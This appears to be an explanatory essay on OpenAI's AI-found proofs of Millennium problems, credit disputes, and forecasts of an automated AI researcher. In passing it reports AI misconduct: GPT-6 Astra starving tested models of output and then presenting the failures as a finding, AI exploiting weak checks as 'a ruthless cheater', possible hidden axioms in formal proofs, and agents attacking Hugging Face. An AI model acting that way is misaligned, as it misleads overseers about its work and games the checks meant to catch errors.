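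OpenAI started the search on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. It used a new internal model to run groups of AI agents on all the open ones. Nearly 100 agents first proved, in about 50 hours, that solutions of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, can blow up with no outside force. Staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler proof and passed useful ideas between groups. The group that found the Navier–Stokes proof had about 10,000 agents, and the proof arrived about 88 hours after the first agents started. Bubeck put the computing cost at several million dollars.

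Another OpenAI model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The check succeeded, so people only need to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians meant. Tao had warned at IPAM that a model might also slip extra axioms into a formal proof, though a reader can look for those. According to TVP World, the Clay Institute will consider awarding the prize only after a solution has appeared in an approved academic outlet, survived at least two years of scrutiny and gained broad acceptance. OpenAI says it won't claim the money. Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta that he was thrilled, and that the heroes of the story were Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

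### The dispute over credit

The rumour concerned Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. They had spent most of a year working on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's approach with the help of several companies' models, including OpenAI's. By 22 August they had a proof, checked in Lean, that the Euler equations blow up under a smooth force. They planned to write it up properly, but when OpenAI heard about their work, they rushed to release their results, 12 hours before the company's announcement. Buckmaster apologised for one of the three papers, which he said "can only be described as AI slop".

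He also suspected that OpenAI had benefited from his work with its products. The Week's *Proof* (2026) quotes him as saying that the model "ripped off" his work, while Scientific American reports OpenAI's denial. The company says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was published. It considers it unlikely, but "cannot rule out", that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models. It credits them with priority on the forced Euler problem.

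The Euler results differ in that only one needs a force, and OpenAI says the proofs also differ considerably. These differences count against direct copying, but they don't settle whether researchers can safely use a company's tools on unpublished work when the company may be competing with them, a question raised in Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Even by OpenAI's account, it benefited from the pair, because a rumour that such problems were starting to be solved persuaded it to commit thousands of agents to them.

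### The October releases

On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model solved or made progress on about 9% of them, close to the one in ten that Tao had imagined in March, although his figure referred to full solutions. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, 2026).

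On 26 October OpenAI released a proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes gluons without the quarks they bind together. Physicists have used the theory for decades without a rigorous proof that it makes mathematical sense. The corresponding Millennium problem requires that proof in four dimensions and a proof of a "mass gap", meaning that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero. OpenAI's system proved the first part, again with a computer check. The second part was still open in late November.

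A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof that month. But Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, objected that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work the proof builds on. Fefferman had made the same point more gently about Navier–Stokes. The complaint is compatible with Chen's claim that models find new results, since mathematicians also build on one another's work, though they are expected to credit it.

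Anthropic also reached such problems. On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude.

### Checking and understanding

The volume of results is a burden on the people who have to read them. The Xena Project (2026), in *...and the proof is checked in Lean*, found that about 45% of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts came with proof code that a computer could check, which leaves roughly 400 without it. Refereeing those at a week each would take one specialist about eight years, and the specialists best able to do it also have their own research. Lean can shorten the work, but readers still have to judge whether a result is interesting and work out whose ideas it uses.

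A correct proof doesn't always teach people much, either. Buckmaster called the first AI-generated proof that Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous" he had ever read. The computer scientist Henry Yuen describes a milder case in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*. In 2016 he proved that when a game's players share linked quantum particles, their chance of winning many rounds at once shrinks as the number of rounds grows. He could not prove that it shrinks exponentially, but OpenAI's system did. Yuen presumed that the proof was right and was pleased that it started where his own paper left off, but said he would need time to digest it.

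At OpenAI's event, Tao compared the difference to two ways of reaching a waterfall. A hiker may see wildlife, meet other walkers and notice a better place to visit next, while a helicopter passenger sees only the waterfall. Mathematicians set hard problems partly for what people discover while failing to solve them. On 3 September, five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) had used this problem in *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* to describe how things could go wrong if a company runs an enormous private search, solves the problem and adds almost nothing to mathematics.

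OpenAI published the proof in a paper that begins with a physical description of the vortex and an 18-page outline of the argument. Some mathematicians were excited, while others feared that such systems would weaken human understanding and effort, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026). Buckmaster was both impressed and worried. In a post that also appears in *The Navier-Stokes Week AI*, he said that he and a model had done in a month what he expected to take years. He compared this to the chess champion Garry Kasparov's defeat by the computer Deep Blue, and thought mathematicians would have to reconsider how they train students, assign credit and choose what to work on.

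OpenAI accepted part of the criticism when it described its October manuscripts as "a form of raw research data", because raw data are of little use until someone has interpreted them. But a correct proof settles an open problem at once, whereas a laboratory that releases raw measurements leaves the discovery for others to make. Specialists still have the slower job of explaining the proof, but mathematicians have traditionally given most of the credit to whoever proves a theorem first.

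## The automated researcher: target dates and sciences that are hard to check

Mathematicians can have a computer check a proof, but few scientific results are that easy to verify. OpenAI's larger goal is an automated researcher, which would have to work in fields without such a check. In a September 2025 a16z interview with Chen and Pachocki, one of them described the goal as "automating the discovery of new ideas". They particularly had their own field, machine learning, in mind, but were also looking at other sciences because automating their own "can get a little bit self-referential".

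### Who set the dates

Pachocki presented the target dates in an October 2025 livestream, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*. He said OpenAI aimed to have a system with the abilities of a research intern by September 2026 and a fully autonomous researcher able to run projects by March 2028. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, repeated both dates on X and added, "We may totally fail at this goal", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. OpenAI's recording, *Sam, Jakub, and Wojciech on the future of OpenAI with audience Q&A* (2025), features Altman, Pachocki and Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI, but not Chen.

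Chen gave similar dates on the Core Memory podcast that December, if an AI-written summary of the interview, *OpenAI Research Chief on AI Advances*, is accurate. According to the summary, he said that within a year AI interns would handle implementation and debugging while people supplied the ideas, and that within two and a half years AI would do research from end to end. Those periods end in December 2026 and June 2028, about three months after Pachocki's dates. Chen was probably rounding the company's targets rather than making his own forecast.

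In June 2026 Chen told Latent Space that people still had some significant ideas to try before models could sustain research by themselves, but that "the window is small". He gave no date for this.

In the livestream, OpenAI's target was a fully autonomous researcher, but by September 2026 the company was describing one that "can work under human supervision". This target is lower, or at least vaguer, because supervision can mean anything from approving a budget to correcting every experiment. OpenAI could therefore declare the 2028 target met while outsiders reasonably disagreed.

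### The intern

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had met the intern target "according to our measurements". Its post, *Research acceleration* (2026), specifies that an intern's tasks are well defined and include some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but it doesn't set a score a system must reach to qualify.

Most of the evidence concerns how much OpenAI's researchers use AI agents. By mid-August, the median researcher by agent use was using over $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and those at the 90th percentile were using over $7,000. Researchers were also running more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI concedes that these figures are hard to interpret. The company had much more computing power than in 2025, so researchers could have run more experiments even if the agents had not improved.

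Success rates are better evidence. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, counting only tasks whose outcome it could determine. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. But people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

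This meets OpenAI's definition of an intern, since interns work under direction, but it is far from what a colleague does, who can take a question and answer it independently. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) rightly reports that OpenAI had met the goal "according to its own metrics".

### Measuring progress in hours

Chen usually describes progress by how long a model can work unaided. At IPAM he said OpenAI was "aggressively hill climbing" on what the published transcript spells as the "meter plot". He almost certainly meant the chart of this measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

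METR measures a model's time horizon. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), its researchers defined this as the time people typically take over tasks that the model completes half the time. They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, gave the same tasks to models, and fitted a curve to the results. If a task takes a person time *t* and the model's horizon is *h*, the model's chance of success is

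*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *β* describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model runs, and a model may finish a five-hour task in ten minutes.

This distinction matters for the figure of "one to five hours of reasoning" in the a16z interview, which doesn't make clear whether the hours are a person's or the model's. *tdko's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong (tdo, 2025), quotes METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Putting both into the formula gives a *β* of about 0.8, so GPT-5 would succeed on about two-thirds of one-hour tasks and one-third of five-hour tasks. If the interview meant human hours, the range fairly described what the model could sometimes do but greatly overstated what a scientist could rely on it to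 do.

Chen's other figure, the "minutes" he gave for early 2025, holds up better, since METR put the best horizon in March 2025 at about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. If that pace continued until March 2028, the horizon would be nearly 600 hours, or about 15 working weeks. Many research projects take about that long, so OpenAI's date is at least consistent with the trend.

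Some forecasters expect the milestone sooner. The nonprofit METR examined OpenAI's rival Anthropic from the inside for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their forecast of a "superhuman AI researcher" to 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Before this update, even the most bullish of them had given it only a 50% chance of arriving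 before 2029.

Their milestone is more demanding than OpenAI's, and their date is earlier. But the forecast relies heavily on one assessment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small experiment on how much a better model speeds up research. Researchers had eight hours to make a program for training a model run faster, and each was randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The experiment compared two models, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with working without AI. The task also had an unusually clear measure of success, since anyone can time a program.

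### Work that needs judgement

Models do worse on work that can't be scored automatically. Kinniment and colleagues also asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites an article in MIT Technology Review. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing good tests is a large part of machine learning research, so the 27-hour figure doesn't show how long a research project a model can handle.

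Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tried to automate its own work. It gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results against the standard they apply to employees. In the October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

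Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every one of those tasks, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that a model can do 65% of the job. The models could suggest promising research directions, for instance, but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text to finish their answers, and 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models.

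Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the main findings. However, two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

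This doesn't refute OpenAI's claim to have built an intern, because Epoch asked for finished work and an intern's work normally needs correcting. One organisation's work also doesn't represent science as a whole. But an automated researcher would need the skills that were missing, and Chen recognises part of the problem. He told Latent Space that people naturally apply lessons from one task to the next, while models still lack much of the context a person has. Progress may also be fastest on the kinds of Epoch tasks that are already easiest. Hong and colleagues had to drop a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try.

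### When the checker is weak

Tao argued at IPAM that automation is useful only to the extent that people can strictly check its output, and that beyond that point AI causes more errors than it fixes. This limit would explain this unevenness. If a model proposes a hundred research strategies and only an expert can tell which are sensible, the expert becomes the bottleneck. Mathematics can therefore take more automation than most fields, but only for proving statements that someone has already written down.

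A weak checker can also be worse than a slow one. Tao gave the example of a supercomputer simulation of the weather. A model trained to match the simulation's forecasts may learn to exploit a quirk that real weather doesn't share, and its score will then keep rising while its forecasts get no better. Tao called AI "a ruthless cheater" because a check that works well among honest colleagues can fail against a system trained to get past it. He suggested limiting the AI's capabilities or bringing people in periodically, but both reduce automation.

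Machine learning is the first field OpenAI wants to automate. It has many quick measurements that reinforcement learning can use, such as how fast a program runs or how well a model predicts text. But these don't remove Chen's doubt about verifying a breakthrough in the field. In the a16z interview, one of the two similarly admitted that even if OpenAI only wanted to reduce prediction error on a fixed set of data, knowing whether it was asking the right questions would be "a fairly open-ended affair". GPT-6 Astra's mistake at Epoch is a small example, because the numbers were real but the model was wrong about what the experiment measured.

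Having a second model check the work would ease the bottleneck if its judgement were good enough. Hong found that the models preferred their own output to better human work, which makes them poorly suited to checking. OpenAI's success figures for its agents also depend on an AI classifier, but its tasks had a known outcome.

Chen said in June that many people were working on ways to extend reinforcement learning to subjective fields, but he hasn't claimed that this problem is solved. His forecast for the other sciences therefore depends either on those methods succeeding or on reasoning skills carrying over from mathematics without them.

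### Biology has a check, but a slow one

Laboratory science is less subjective than creative writing, because persuasive writing can't change whether a cell responds to a drug. But its claims can still be hard to check, because an experiment may take weeks, cost a great deal and leave several explanations possible.

The collection by Bubeck and colleagues includes a case from the laboratory of Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory in the US. His team had spent months trying to explain a change in human T cells, a type of immune cell, after exposure to 2-deoxyglucose, a sugar that cells absorb but cannot use for energy. Given an unpublished chart, GPT-5 Pro suggested within minutes that the sugar was interfering with the chains of sugar molecules that cells attach to their proteins, rather than leaving the cells short of fuel, as one would naturally suspect. It also proposed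 an experiment to test the idea, and OpenAI says the experiment proved the explanation right.

This result is stronger than a plausible hypothesis, because an experiment could have contradicted it, but narrower than what an automated researcher would have to produce. Biochemists already knew that 2-deoxyglucose can disrupt those sugar chains, and the model connected that known effect with a puzzling result. People had chosen the question, grown the cells and made the measurements. OpenAI also selected this case, so it doesn't show how often the model's explanations fail. That rate matters because a laboratory that had to test ten confident suggestions to find a good one might save no time.

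### What sets the pace

The slogan of doing 25 years of science in five is Kevin Weil's, not Chen's, but it gives a useful number to test. Research would have to go five times as fast, so a project would have to take 80% less time. Suppose half of a biology project is spent waiting for experiments and the other half on reading, planning, analysis and writing. If AI reduced the second half to nothing, the project would go only twice as fast. To reach five times, the laboratory would also have to cut its experimental time by 60%.

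The sceptics' main argument is that real-world testing takes time. A trial that follows patients for two years takes two years, however quickly someone designed the drug. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton have argued that real-world feedback limits how fast people can turn new methods into useful ones. They also doubt that science is short of output. The number of papers has grown enormously over the decades without matching growth in progress, so tools that help scientists write more papers may make the problem worse. When MIT Technology Review asked Kapoor about METR's results, he said he was not surprised to see models fall short on open-ended tasks, and he welcomed the attempt to test them.

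One good reply is that AI could reduce the number of experiments as well as the work around them. If Unutmaz's team had had the right explanation at the start, it might have avoided months of tests on wrong ones. Laboratories can also run more experiments in parallel when a model helps to plan and analyse them. Neither reply helps much with a long clinical trial, but most research doesn't involve one, and many drugs fail because the idea behind them was wrong. Better early choices about what to test could save years even if every trial took as long as before. It is still mostly unknown whether models make better choices, and METR and Epoch found them weakest at choosing.

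OpenAI's survey of scientists who use ChatGPT can't settle this, because scientists may truthfully report that ChatGPT saves them a day of analysis every week while their next set of cells still takes a month to grow. It would be more informative to compare how long similar projects take from question to confirmed result with and without AI.

Safety may also slow the automated researcher. In an essay published the day OpenAI announced its intern, and quoted by Kahn, Pachocki warned that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer". He expected confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress, and he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. OpenAI had just slowed its own work after its agents attacked Hugging Face, pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In August,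 further security rules cut the computing used for experiments on its Astra models by 59% in a week. OpenAI reports that researchers moved most of that computing to other models, so the restrictions mostly redirected their work rather than reducing it.
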